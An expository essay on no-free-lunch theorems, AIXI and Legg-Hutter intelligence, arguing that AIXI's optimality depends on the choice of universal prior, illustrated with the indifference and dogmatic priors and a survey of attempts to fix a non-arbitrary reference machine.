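*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad bowls. A prediction rule needs an answer for each of seven possible records of earlier bowls (the empty one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third), so there are 2⁷, or 128, rules. Each rule gets all three predictions right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three, and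 none right in one. If all eight sequences have equal weight, every rule is right half the time on average, including the rule that always expects the next bowl to be unlike the last.

In a finite problem, a tie on average is a stronger property than being undominated. If one of the 128 rules dominated another, its average would be higher, so the tie implies that none does. But rules can be undominated without tying. In the original urn problem, "green only" and never answering "urn 1" are both undominated, yet their average losses with equal weights on the urns are 2.1 and 5. For general agents the tie can't be stated in this form, because infinitely many environments cannot have equal weights, but Leike and Hutter's theorem needs no weights.

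The tie is also easily broken. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem in 1997 for search algorithms, which look for the best value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a finite set of equally likely functions. All algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set.

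For example, suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, A, B or C, with equal probability. Any search order takes two boxes on average. If we learn that the prize is never in C, the set is no longer closed under permutation, since swapping B and C would put the prize in C. Opening A and then B now takes 1.5 boxes on average, while opening C, then A, then B takes 2.5. The longer search is dominated, because it takes one more box wherever the prize is. Igel and Toussaint add that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the tie disappears except in a few extreme cases. Leike and Hutter's result, by contrast, still holds however many environments one adds to the computable ones.

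### Uniform weights are also a prior

The standard reply to Wolpert is that equal weights are not neutral. After two tasty bowls, the two sequences still possible, one with a tasty third bowl and one without, have equal weight, so the chance of a third tasty bowl is still one half. With more mornings, it would still be one half after a thousand tasty bowls in a row. In an example from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), the sky has been blue for a thousand years, but under a uniform prior over its possible colours, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise identifies the equal weights as a uniform prior and observes that they make learning impossible, so all learners can be expected to do equally well.

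A uniform prior over sequences is about as strong an assumption as a prior can be. It gives every sequence the same probability that tosses of a fair coin would, so a person with this prior behaves like someone who is certain that a fair coin decides each bowl, which is only one of the computable environments. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who notes that over infinite sequences the uniform prior gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer can generate.

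Wolpert agreed that a different prior would favour some algorithms, but argued in defence that it could just as easily favour their rivals. He found that the algorithms tie again when averaged over all priors, so he regarded the uniform case as typical and asked anyone who prefers an algorithm to show that the true prior favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that an average over priors also needs weights, so it faces the same objection as the uniform prior. They also see no reason to accept that the universe has a "true prior" from which it draws learning problems, and they place the burden of proof on Wolpert. Their reply seems right to me as an answer to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't support any particular alternative to the uniform prior.

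Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem, which needs no prior. For any rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. In the oatmeal example, some sequence makes a given rule wrong every morning, while a rule that predicts that sequence is right every morning. Leike and Hutter's theorem is a stronger statement of the same kind: for any policy and any rival that acts differently, there is an environment in which the policy does better than the rival.

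### When early mistakes cost nothing

In some settings, one method can dominate another even without a prior. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies predictors that see an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time. In the simplest version, a predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, however many it made before. One predictor dominates another if it succeeds on every sequence the other does and at least one more.

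By this standard, every computable predictor is dominated by another computable one. Given a predictor P, take the sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what P predicts. P is wrong about every symbol of it, yet a computer can generate the sequence by running P. Now define a new predictor that expects this sequence for as long as the data match it, and copies P after the first mismatch. The new predictor succeeds on the added sequence. On any other sequence it copies P from some point on, so it succeeds wherever P does. The same construction then improves on the new predictor, and so on without end. (If uncomputable sequences count as well, the construction also improves on predictors that no computer can run. If only computable sequences count, some of those predictors escape it. Solomonoff's, for instance, eventually stops making errors on every computable sequence.)

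So domination excludes no policy in Leike and Hutter's setting and every computable predictor in Belot's, which makes the criterion vacuous in both. The results differ because early mistakes matter only in Leike and Hutter's setting. If the data match the added sequence for a while and then depart from it, the new predictor may make an error that P would have avoided. This error doesn't affect the comparison under Belot's standard, which covers only long-run performance. But it can reduce discounted value, and the new predictor doesn't dominate P if it earns less in even one environment.

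Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more constructive conclusion from the prior-free theorem. They argue that many standard methods take both data and a model, a set of hypotheses chosen by the user, as input, so they should not be judged as fixed rules from data to predictions. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory can show that, relative to a suitable model, this is better than picking the hypothesis that makes the most errors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that there is no such justification for the model itself, since every model is a bad choice in some situations.

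For an agent facing the sign, the model could be the assumption that the sign is right nine times in ten, wherever the reward is. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to follow the sign rather than do the opposite, whichever side they expect the reward to be on. They could support the assumption with the record of similar signs, but that record is evidence about the next sign only if they have already ruled out, or given little weight to, the worlds in which the next sign breaks the pattern.

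## Optimality on average: how the choice of prior decides which agent is best

Even when no policy dominates any other, we can rank policies by weighting the environments and comparing average rewards. AIXI ranks first if the weights come from its own universal prior. But there are infinitely many universal priors, and AIXI can rank almost last under a different one. This contradicts Hutter's claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, since such an agent should rank near the top whichever universal prior is chosen.

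### Legg-Hutter intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula for the intelligence Υ of a policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the value of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine. The weights therefore form a universal prior.

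The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment among many. A program that keeps a table showing which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments. The score rises again if the table also takes the program's previous actions into account, because the program can then learn to alternate between two actions when doing so brings more reward.

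In the coin game, with equal weights on fair and biased coins, always guessing 1 scores 0.34, always guessing 2 scores 0.53, and the one-toss learner scores 0.55. These scores are averages under a prior, and so is a policy's intelligence in the general formula, which is its value in the mixture of all environments. AIXI maximizes that value by definition, so it has the highest possible score.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal", which means that against any rival policy, its gains in some environments at least make up for its losses in others when they are weighted by the prior. The weighted sum of these gains and losses is the policy's intelligence minus the rival's, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no rival has a higher intelligence score. Leike concludes that maximal intelligence, balanced Pareto optimality and Bayes-optimality are the same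 property.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and another always gives 0. The lowest-scoring agent plans as well as AIXI but tries to minimise its reward.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with programs of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments need longer ones. This makes the reference machine more important, since it determines which environments have short programs.

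### Moving the weights

*Universal Intelligence* describes its measure as free of subjective criteria, but it also states that a different reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. According to the paper, the effect should be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple.

A universal prior only has to give every computable environment some positive weight. We can therefore take any universal prior and move 99 per cent of its weight to one computable environment of our choice. Every other environment keeps a hundredth of its former weight, so the new prior is still universal.

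Leike and Hutter use this freedom to choose a prior for the measure that gives AIXI a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action under the original prior is to go left. Some computable environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is left, and 1 forever otherwise. If we move 99 per cent of the measure's weight to this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. An AIXI built with the new prior would not go left first, but we could choose a third prior that gives that agent a low score in the same way.

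Here the agent stays the same and the prior used for scoring changes. Leike and Hutter also construct two priors that make AIXI misbehave when the agent itself uses them.

### The indifference prior

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its first m rewards. Leike and Hutter build a new reference machine from an ordinary one. The new machine treats the first m bits of its input as a key and runs the rest as a program on the ordinary machine. When the agent acts at step k, the new machine passes the action to the program unchanged if bit k of the key is 0, and passes the opposite action if it is 1.

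The prior treats a program's bits as tosses of a fair coin, so all 2^m keys are equally likely. Whatever the agent does, the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. In symbols, if ξ is the ordinary mixture, ξ′ the new one, and a the agent's first m actions, then

ξ′(percepts | a) = 2^(−m) · Σ ξ(percepts | a ⊕ s),

where the sum runs over all keys s, and a ⊕ s is the list of actions after the key has flipped some of them. As s runs through all the keys, a ⊕ s runs through all possible lists of actions, whichever list a we started with. The sum is therefore the same for every a. The agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to receive, and every policy is Bayes-optimal.

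In Hutter's two worlds, for example, flipping the first action turns each world into the other, so the new machine gives them equal weight, however unequal their weights were before. The agent can't overcome this by learning, because the bits of the key are independent. If action 0 was rewarded at step 1, the agent still can't predict which action will be rewarded at step 2, just as a thousand tasty bowls of oatmeal gave no information about the next one under a uniform prior.

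The indifference prior makes Bayes-optimality vacuous only for agents with a fixed lifetime m. The universal Turing machine that defines the prior has to be built for a particular m, so the proof no longer works if the agent starts to care about rewards after step m while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction also works for agents that never stop caring about the future. Choose any computable policy, such as "always take action 0", and call it the dogma. Then define a threatening environment as follows:

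1. While the agent follows the dogma, its percepts have the same probabilities as in the ordinary universal mixture.
2. From the agent's first deviation onwards, the reward is 0 at every step.

Now give this environment 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture the remaining 1 per cent. Every computable environment is part of the ordinary mixture, so the new prior is universal. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. (The name is awkward next to the complete class theorem, where a non-dogmatic prior was one that gives every state positive weight. The dogmatic prior is non-dogmatic in that sense.)

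Suppose that after some history, following the dogma has a value of 0.3 under the ordinary mixture. It has the same value in the threatening environment, because the two are identical for an agent that obeys. If the agent deviates, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting 0 and a 1 per cent chance of getting at most 1, so its expected value is at most 0.01. The agent therefore obeys, and would consider deviating only if the value of obeying fell to 0.01 or below.

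Unlike in the coin game, experience never corrects this prior as long as the agent obeys. The threatening environment and the ordinary mixture then give every percept the same probability, so the odds between them are still 99 to 1 after a million steps. The agent could test the threat only by deviating, which looks like a bad idea because of the threat.

The agent still learns in other respects. Within the ordinary mixture, it may become almost certain that some other action would earn the maximum reward from now on. But that mixture has only 1 per cent of the weight, so the value of deviating is still at most 0.01.

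Leike and Hutter illustrate the damage with a task in which the agent predicts the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while an agent that tosses a coin earns 1/2. AIXI could do better than either by reversing the answers it has learned to recognise as wrong, but it would then be deviating from the dogma.

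In a bandit problem, where an agent chooses among slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts, the same prior can keep AIXI on one arm as long as that arm pays something. If that arm pays 0.1 on average and another pays 0.9, AIXI may never try the better one.

These examples contradict the claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a nonzero prior probability. The dogmatic prior gives the prediction task and the bandit nonzero probability, but AIXI can keep behaving badly in both.

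### Any computable policy can come close to the top

AIXI obeys a dogma only while the value of obeying stays above the threshold, which was 0.01 in the example. With discounting, the designer of the prior can make AIXI obey for long enough that any later disobedience hardly matters. For γ = 0.95, everything after the first 90 steps makes up less than 1 per cent of a policy's value. There are finitely many histories of up to 90 steps, and after each of them, obeying has positive expected reward under the ordinary mixture. If the designer sets the threshold below the smallest of these values, AIXI obeys for 90 steps whatever happens. Its value in every environment, computable or not, is then within 0.01 of the dogma's.

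It follows that some AIXIs are extremely unintelligent by the standard of another universal prior. To construct one, we need a computable policy with nearly the lowest possible score. The worst agent, which tries to minimise its reward, is uncomputable, but we can store what it would do in the first 90 steps in a huge table and let the policy act arbitrarily afterwards. If we make this policy the dogma, AIXI scores almost as badly as the worst agent.

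AIXI always has the highest score under its own prior. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a particular policy almost exactly, so that policy also has nearly the highest score under that prior. So for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it is nearly optimal on average.

For agents with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is exactly optimal under some universal prior. Under that prior, the policy's action is the only optimal one in every situation the policy can lead to.

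Every computable policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts all its weight on an environment made to reward it. Nearly the same is true if we exclude such closed-minded priors by requiring some weight on every computable environment. The dogmatic prior meets this requirement and still lets almost any behaviour count as almost optimal.

### Why prediction escapes

The invariance theorem holds for any two universal machines, including an ordinary machine and a dogmatic one. With a threshold of 0.01, running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most 7 extra bits, because an event with probability 0.01 needs just under 7 bits to specify. For a pure predictor, this raises the bound on errors by only 7 over an infinite sequence. In the prediction task above, the same 7 bits can make AIXI lose two thirds of the available reward for as long as it runs.

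Like the player in the coin game, a pure predictor sees what comes next regardless of its guess, so it can't avoid evidence against a wrong hypothesis. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) mentions a response to the problem of machine dependence, which is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. But the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture differ only in what follows a deviation, and an obedient agent never collects data about that.

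An acting agent has one guarantee of this kind, called on-policy convergence. For any policy and any environment in the class, as the agent follows the policy, the mixture's estimate of the policy's value converges to its true value in that environment with probability 1. Hutter proved a weaker version, which Leike strengthened. The result holds for every universal prior, including the dogmatic ones.

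In the prediction task, AIXI therefore correctly learns that its current behaviour will earn it about 1/3. It also believes that any other behaviour would earn at most 0.01, although answering correctly every time would earn 1. On-policy convergence doesn't apply to this second belief, because the belief concerns policies that the agent isn't following. An agent can thus predict its own future rewards almost perfectly and still act far from optimally.

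### Short horizons and recoverable environments

Leike and Hutter note two exceptions. The first is that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it always looks only one step ahead. They explain that such an agent considers only its next reward, so the threat of hell (their word for zero reward forever) cannot deter it.

This explanation needs a qualification, because the threatened zeros start with the deviation itself, so even an agent that cares only about the next reward has a reason to obey. But that agent ignores the later rewards for obeying. When the dogma prescribes an answer that the agent has learned is wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying at that step, so the small chance that the threat is empty makes deviating the better choice. The agent gives the right answer and receives a reward of 1, which refutes the threat. With a longer horizon, the later rewards would have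 led it to obey. In the bandit, the dogma's arm gives an average reward of 0.1 at every step, while the agent expects at most 0.01 from deviating, so it obeys even with a one-step horizon.

The second exception involves Markov decision processes, environments in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. A process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always get back to any situation, so there are no traps. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent's value approaches the best attainable if the agent's prior covers only ergodic processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon keeps growing. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's plans.

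With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is always about 20 steps. If the reward at step i is instead weighted by 1/i², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Suppose it takes 500 steps to explore an environment thoroughly. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead may never find this worthwhile, but for one that looks 50,000 steps ahead, exploring takes only 1 per cent of the horizon. As the agent ages, the reward it might lose by exploring eventually becomes small compared with what it might gain.

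Leike adds that both conditions matter. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock the agent in even when every environment in the class is ergodic, because an agent that looks 20 steps ahead can hardly distinguish a thousand steps without reward from hell. The agent's prior must also be restricted to ergodic processes. AIXI with a dogmatic universal prior can get stuck even in an ergodic environment, because it still gives weight to hells that this environment doesn't contain. The guarantee thus comes from an assumption about the environment class, which someone has to justify.

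### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter themselves say that the machines behind these priors "should be considered unnatural", but we cannot say what is unnatural about the priors. That makes it harder to dismiss them on the grounds that nobody would use them.

One proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine. This is meant to exclude machines on which strange environments have very short programs. The following table gives upper bounds on the translators' lengths. K(·) is the length of the shortest description on the ordinary machine, and each entry in the middle column also includes a constant.

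| Machine | Bits needed to run it on the ordinary machine | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(ordinary machine) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic prior, threshold ε | K(ordinary machine) + K(dogma) + K(ε) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The requirement works well against the indifference prior. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the second translator is 1,000 bits long, and the machine has no shorter programs. The requirement works badly against the dogmatic prior, where a threshold of 0.01 needs only 7 bits and a threshold of one in a million needs 20. The first translator is also short if the dogma is simple, such as "always take action 0". Some of the results above need more bits. For example, making AIXI obey through 90 disastrous steps may require an extremely low threshold. But a dogma that yields reasonably high reward throughout, like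 the one in the prediction task, doesn't require one that low.

Short translators do limit the damage in one sense. If the translators have c and d bits, changing machines shrinks an environment's weight by a factor of at most about 2^c in one direction and 2^d in the other. An AIXI built for one machine therefore scores at least 2^(−c−d) times the highest possible score on the other. With translators of 7 and 100 bits, this fraction is 2^(−107), so the guarantee is practically worthless. In prediction, the translator's length is added to the number of errors, but in this bound the lengths appear in an exponent.

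Leike gives an even stranger example, which concerns AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches for programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their own expected reward. At each step, it follows the one with the highest claimed reward. Leike modifies the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and produces an absurd output if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it never does, so the modified machine always gives the same outputs as the original. The prior is also the same, so AIXI is unaffected. But to prove that a program never overstates its reward, AIXItl would have to prove that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove that. AIXItl therefore never accepts any program. The translator from the original machine to the modified one has zero bits, so neither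 translator lengths nor even the prior itself would reveal the problem.

It is also unclear whether a dogmatic agent is making a mistake. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". Any intelligent player will have learned to say "yes" by the thirteenth note, but unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. The paper still counts "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it is the most likely to succeed given what the player knows. That seems right only because we share the assumption that such ambushes are rare. A player whose prior gave this ambush a high weight would deliberately say "no", and the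 formula would rate this player above the others if we used the same prior for scoring.

The reply is still right that the theorems show only that bad universal priors exist, not that they are common. They give no reason to think that a prior based on an ordinary programming language would put 99 per cent of its weight on a threat. *Universal Intelligence* also found that natural choices of machine made little difference to its ranking of simple agents. A designer may reasonably conclude that an ordinary language is safe enough, but this is a judgement about a particular prior. Calling AIXI optimal without qualification requires a general rule that separates natural machines from contrived ones. Markus Müller searched for such a rule in 2010 and failed to find one, and Leike and Hutter point out that limiting the length of the translator between a machine and a reference machine only moves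 the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

Laurent Orseau proved that under any universal prior, even a natural one, AIXI stops exploring too early in some computable environments. To avoid this, a designer has to make the agent explore more than AIXI does, and the resulting agent is no longer the best on average under that prior.

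## Attempts to single out a prior that is not arbitrary

AIXI is optimal without qualification only if some universal prior is better justified than the others. One can look for a principle that selects such a prior, choose one by convention, as with a unit of length, or make only claims that hold under every universal prior. Statisticians were looking for a principle for choosing priors long before anyone asked about universal machines.

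### Objective priors in statistics

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. For a continuous quantity, the result depends on how we describe the quantity. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads. Equal weight on all values of θ gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below 1/2. But we could describe the coin by its chance of landing heads twice in a row, θ². Equal weight on all values of θ² gives the same event a probability of 1/4, because θ is below 1/2 exactly when θ² is below 1/4.

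In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that does not depend on how the parameter is expressed. It weights each value of θ by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish that value from nearby ones. For a fixed number of coin tosses, where θ is the probability of heads, the weight is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Applying the rule to θ² instead of θ gives the same probabilities.

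But Jeffreys's prior depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose a coin with probability θ of heads lands tails three times and then heads. If the plan was to toss it four times, the posterior mean of θ is 0.30. If the plan was to stop at the first head, the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)) and the posterior mean is 0.22, although the coin and the tosses are the same.

The rule is circular for a learning agent, which needs a prior to choose its policy. The policy determines which data the agent will see, and therefore the Fisher information and the prior. In a bandit problem, for example, a policy that never pulls the second arm yields no information about that arm, so the rule gives no prior for its payout.

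José Bernardo's reference priors, from 1979, maximise the information we would expect to gain from repeating an experiment endlessly. For a single continuous quantity, this usually gives Jeffreys's prior. With several quantities, the reference prior depends on which one we want to estimate. In Stein's example, Jeffreys's prior for the ten means is flat. If all ten means are zero, using this prior to estimate the sum of their squares gives 20 on average, although the true sum is 0. The reference prior for that sum gives much more weight to small means, but the reference prior for a single mean is flat.

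Computable environments form an infinite list without continuous coordinates, so Jeffreys's formula doesn't apply to the list as a whole. Bernardo's idea makes sense for a finite list if the data eventually reveal which entry is true. The experiment then removes all the initial uncertainty, which is greatest when the weights are equal, so his idea leads to the same prior as the principle of indifference. On an infinite list, we can always increase the uncertainty by spreading the weight more thinly, so no prior is best.

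### Machines that emulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to assign weights to the universal machines themselves, based on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. He considers a process that feeds random bits to a universal machine until they happen to make it behave like another machine, then feeds random bits to that machine, and so on. If the process spent a stable share of its time on each machine in the long run, these shares, called a stationary distribution, would be a natural set of weights.

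Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all machines. Suppose we alter every machine by swapping two outputs, so that it prints 10 where it used to print 01, and vice versa. If a program makes machine A behave like machine B, the same program makes the altered A behave like the altered B. The swap therefore leaves the emulation relations between machines unchanged, so a stationary distribution would have to give each machine the same probability as its altered version. But there are infinitely many ways to rearrange outputs, so infinitely many machines would need equal probabilities, which can't add up to one.

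Müller thinks the failure suggests that every other attempt to remove machine-dependence must fail too. He also finds that restricting the process to a subclass of machines can remove some of the dependence in some situations, but then someone has to choose the subclass.

The same symmetry affects the demand for short translators in both directions, which needs a reference machine to measure from. Replacing the reference machine with a cluster of machines that translate easily into one another, as ordinary programming languages do, does not avoid the symmetry. If we rearrange the outputs of all these languages in the same way, the altered languages translate into one another with exactly the same programs, so they form an equally tight cluster. For an agent, the rearrangement could swap rewards of 0 and 1 after one particular observation.

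### Stricter definitions

In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) ask whether a stricter definition would narrow the choice of machine. A machine's complexity function gives the length of the shortest program for each string. Kolmogorov required only that the machine be optimal, meaning that its shortest programs are at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. Solomonoff required it to be universal, meaning that for every other machine there is a fixed prefix that, when added to that machine's programs, makes it imitate that machine exactly. Some optimal machines are not universal, such as one that accepts only programs of even length.

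For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the stricter definition excludes some machines but no complexity functions. On any optimal machine, a program that starts with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest one for its output, because a shorter program can describe the run. We can reassign all programs that start this way to a universal machine, which makes the altered machine universal without changing the length of any shortest program. Bauwens and colleagues prove similar results for several other versions of complexity and leave one open. The stricter definition would not exclude the machine behind the dogmatic prior, because that machine is already universal in the strict sense.

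Bauwens and colleagues also show how to build a machine around a chosen list of operations, such as swapping the two halves of a pair. The machine reserves a ten-bit code for each operation and has one further code for running the programs of the original machine. Each operation on the list then adds at most 10 bits to a string's complexity, and no complexity rises by more than 10 bits compared with the original machine. They suggest using the method to obtain explicit constants in proofs. But since such a machine exists for any such list, we can't recognise a natural machine by how few bits our preferred operations add.

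Another idea, which Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes to Legg and Hutter, is to use the simplest universal machine, meaning the one with the fewest states. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that two states are enough if the machine's tape can hold sufficiently many different symbols, so we would still have to decide how to trade states against symbols. We would also have to decide how to encode actions and rewards on the tape.

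### Treating reward and punishment alike

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness turned the intelligence formula into a practical test by sampling random programs from a small programming language. They called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. The first machine they tried gave sensible results, and minor changes to it made no qualitative difference. This is some evidence that natural machines give sensible results, though Legg and Veness concede it is only one data point.

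Their prior is symmetric: each environment has the same weight as its copy with the rewards reversed, so that a reward of r becomes 1 − r on our scale. If an agent that acts at random earns 0.7 in some environment, it earns 0.3 in the reversed copy, so its overall score is exactly one half. *Universal Intelligence* had ranked random behaviour above only those agents that try to do badly.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proves more generally that, under a symmetric prior, the scores of an agent and its dual add up to 1. An agent's dual acts as the agent would if all its rewards were reversed. (The paper centres its scale on zero, so there the dual's score is the negative of the agent's.) An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual and therefore scores one half.

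Requiring the prior to be symmetric excludes some of the odd results from the previous section. For example, some universal prior makes "always take action 0" nearly optimal, but no symmetric prior can, because this policy ignores rewards.

However, an agent with a symmetric prior can still get stuck. Suppose a prior gives 1 per cent of its weight to a symmetric universal mixture and splits the other 99 per cent equally between two environments. One is the threatening environment for the dogma "always pull the first arm", in which any deviation brings a reward of 0 forever. The other is its reversed copy, in which any deviation brings a reward of 1 forever. The resulting prior is symmetric and universal. While the agent follows the dogma, all three components give the same probabilities to what it sees, so their weights never change. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most 0.495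 + 0.01 = 0.505. An agent that has only ever pulled the first arm, and has learned that it gives a reward of 0.6, will stay with it even if the second arm gives 0.9. Under the original dogmatic prior, the agent would follow the dogma as long as it expected a reward above about 0.01, and symmetry only raises that threshold to about one half.

### Averaging over machines

If no universal machine stands out, we could try to avoid favouring any by averaging over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* studies this option, using a set of weights on the machines, called a hyperprior, to average their priors.

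The main theorem states that the averages obtained in this way are exactly the Solomonoff priors we already had. It is easy to see that averaging gives nothing new, since an average of universal mixtures is another universal mixture. For the converse, take any Solomonoff prior ξ and any average c over all the machines. Because ξ mixes all priors of this general kind, it already contains c with some positive weight. Remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale the rest, which gives another Solomonoff prior, ξ′. Then

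ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc,

so ξ is itself an average over all the machines, with most of the weight on the machine for ξ′. Even a dogmatic prior is an average of this kind. Averaging therefore excludes nothing unless we restrict the hyperprior, and the choice of a machine has become the choice of a hyperprior.

The hierarchy helps in a different way, because data can correct the hyperprior. Suppose someone draws many sequences independently from one unknown source, and the hyperprior gives that source a weight of 1/1,000. The predictor then gives the data at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the source gives them. Each halving of probability adds one bit of loss, so the total excess loss is at most about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per sequence over 1,000 sequences. But as we saw, an agent's own data can't correct a dogma that it has always obeyed.

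Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* why experience would not be enough to give us the hyperprior, even though people have learned a great deal from it about which patterns to expect. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day, the creatures receive one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains all functions in equal shares, the survivors all return these three numbers unchanged, but they are split equally among the 19 possible responses to a different fourth number. Only 1 in 19 survives the fourth day, the same as by chance.

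The survivors do better if the initial population is weighted towards functions that simple circuits can compute. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this realistic, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. This may explain why we prefer simple patterns, but it justifies relying on that preference in future only if we already expect it to keep working.

### Agreeing on a machine

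A reference machine can also be chosen by convention, without showing that the choice is non-arbitrary. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could make a non-arbitrary choice, but he expected complexities on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*. Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate larger differences, of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because interpreters for languages such as Pascal once took up several kilobytes. Levin and Chaitin each proposed a specific machine, but neither became a standard. John Tromp later found a system in which a universal interpreter needs only 425 bits.

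Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where even a few hundred bits are too many. In a universal prior, for example, a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. A standard machine would let everyone calculate the same intelligence scores in principle, but it would give no one a reason to act on them. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests treating the variety of machines as an advantage. For example, a machine on which chess environments have short programs could be used to measure chess intelligence.

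Ebtekar and colleagues propose a convention in which every observer uses the same machine but puts its own background knowledge into an oracle q, a store of data that programs can consult. The oracle for an AI system might contain its hard disk and a snapshot of the web. Using a long piece of code from the oracle adds little to a program's length, because the program only needs to point to it. If an observer would rather use another machine, the oracle can include an interpreter for it. The prior then favours whatever that observer can easily access, which need not be simple in any absolute sense.

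They prove that for any data x and any rival predictor with code p,

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant.

The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave the data. The term I(p : x | q) is the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on x if we added the rival's code to its oracle. The constant depends only on the shared machine. A rival that stores next year's share prices can beat the universal predictor by a wide margin, but nobody can write that rival today. A rival with endless random bits has infinitely complex code, but the bound stays small because random bits normally contain no information about the data.

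This seems to me the best answer so far for prediction, because it replaces a preference for certain machines with facts about what an observer knows. The choice of shared machine and the arrangement of the oracle's contents are still somewhat arbitrary. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the arrangement problem with Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. Directions to *Hamlet* in that library are as long as the play, unless someone has put the play in a conspicuous place.

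The theorem doesn't carry over to action. If a dogmatic prior keeps an agent on the worse arm of a bandit, the agent still predicts its percepts exactly as well as the ordinary mixture does. An oracle that records what happened when others pulled the better arm might help, but only if the prior treats those records as evidence about what would happen if this agent pulled that arm.

### Claims that hold for every machine

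The remaining strategy avoids choosing a machine by asserting only what is true for all of them. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), Müller defends and McQueen criticises a theory that adopts this standard. The theory represents an observer's state as a string of bits, uses a universal prior to give the chances of the next bit, and counts as predictions only statements that hold for every universal machine.

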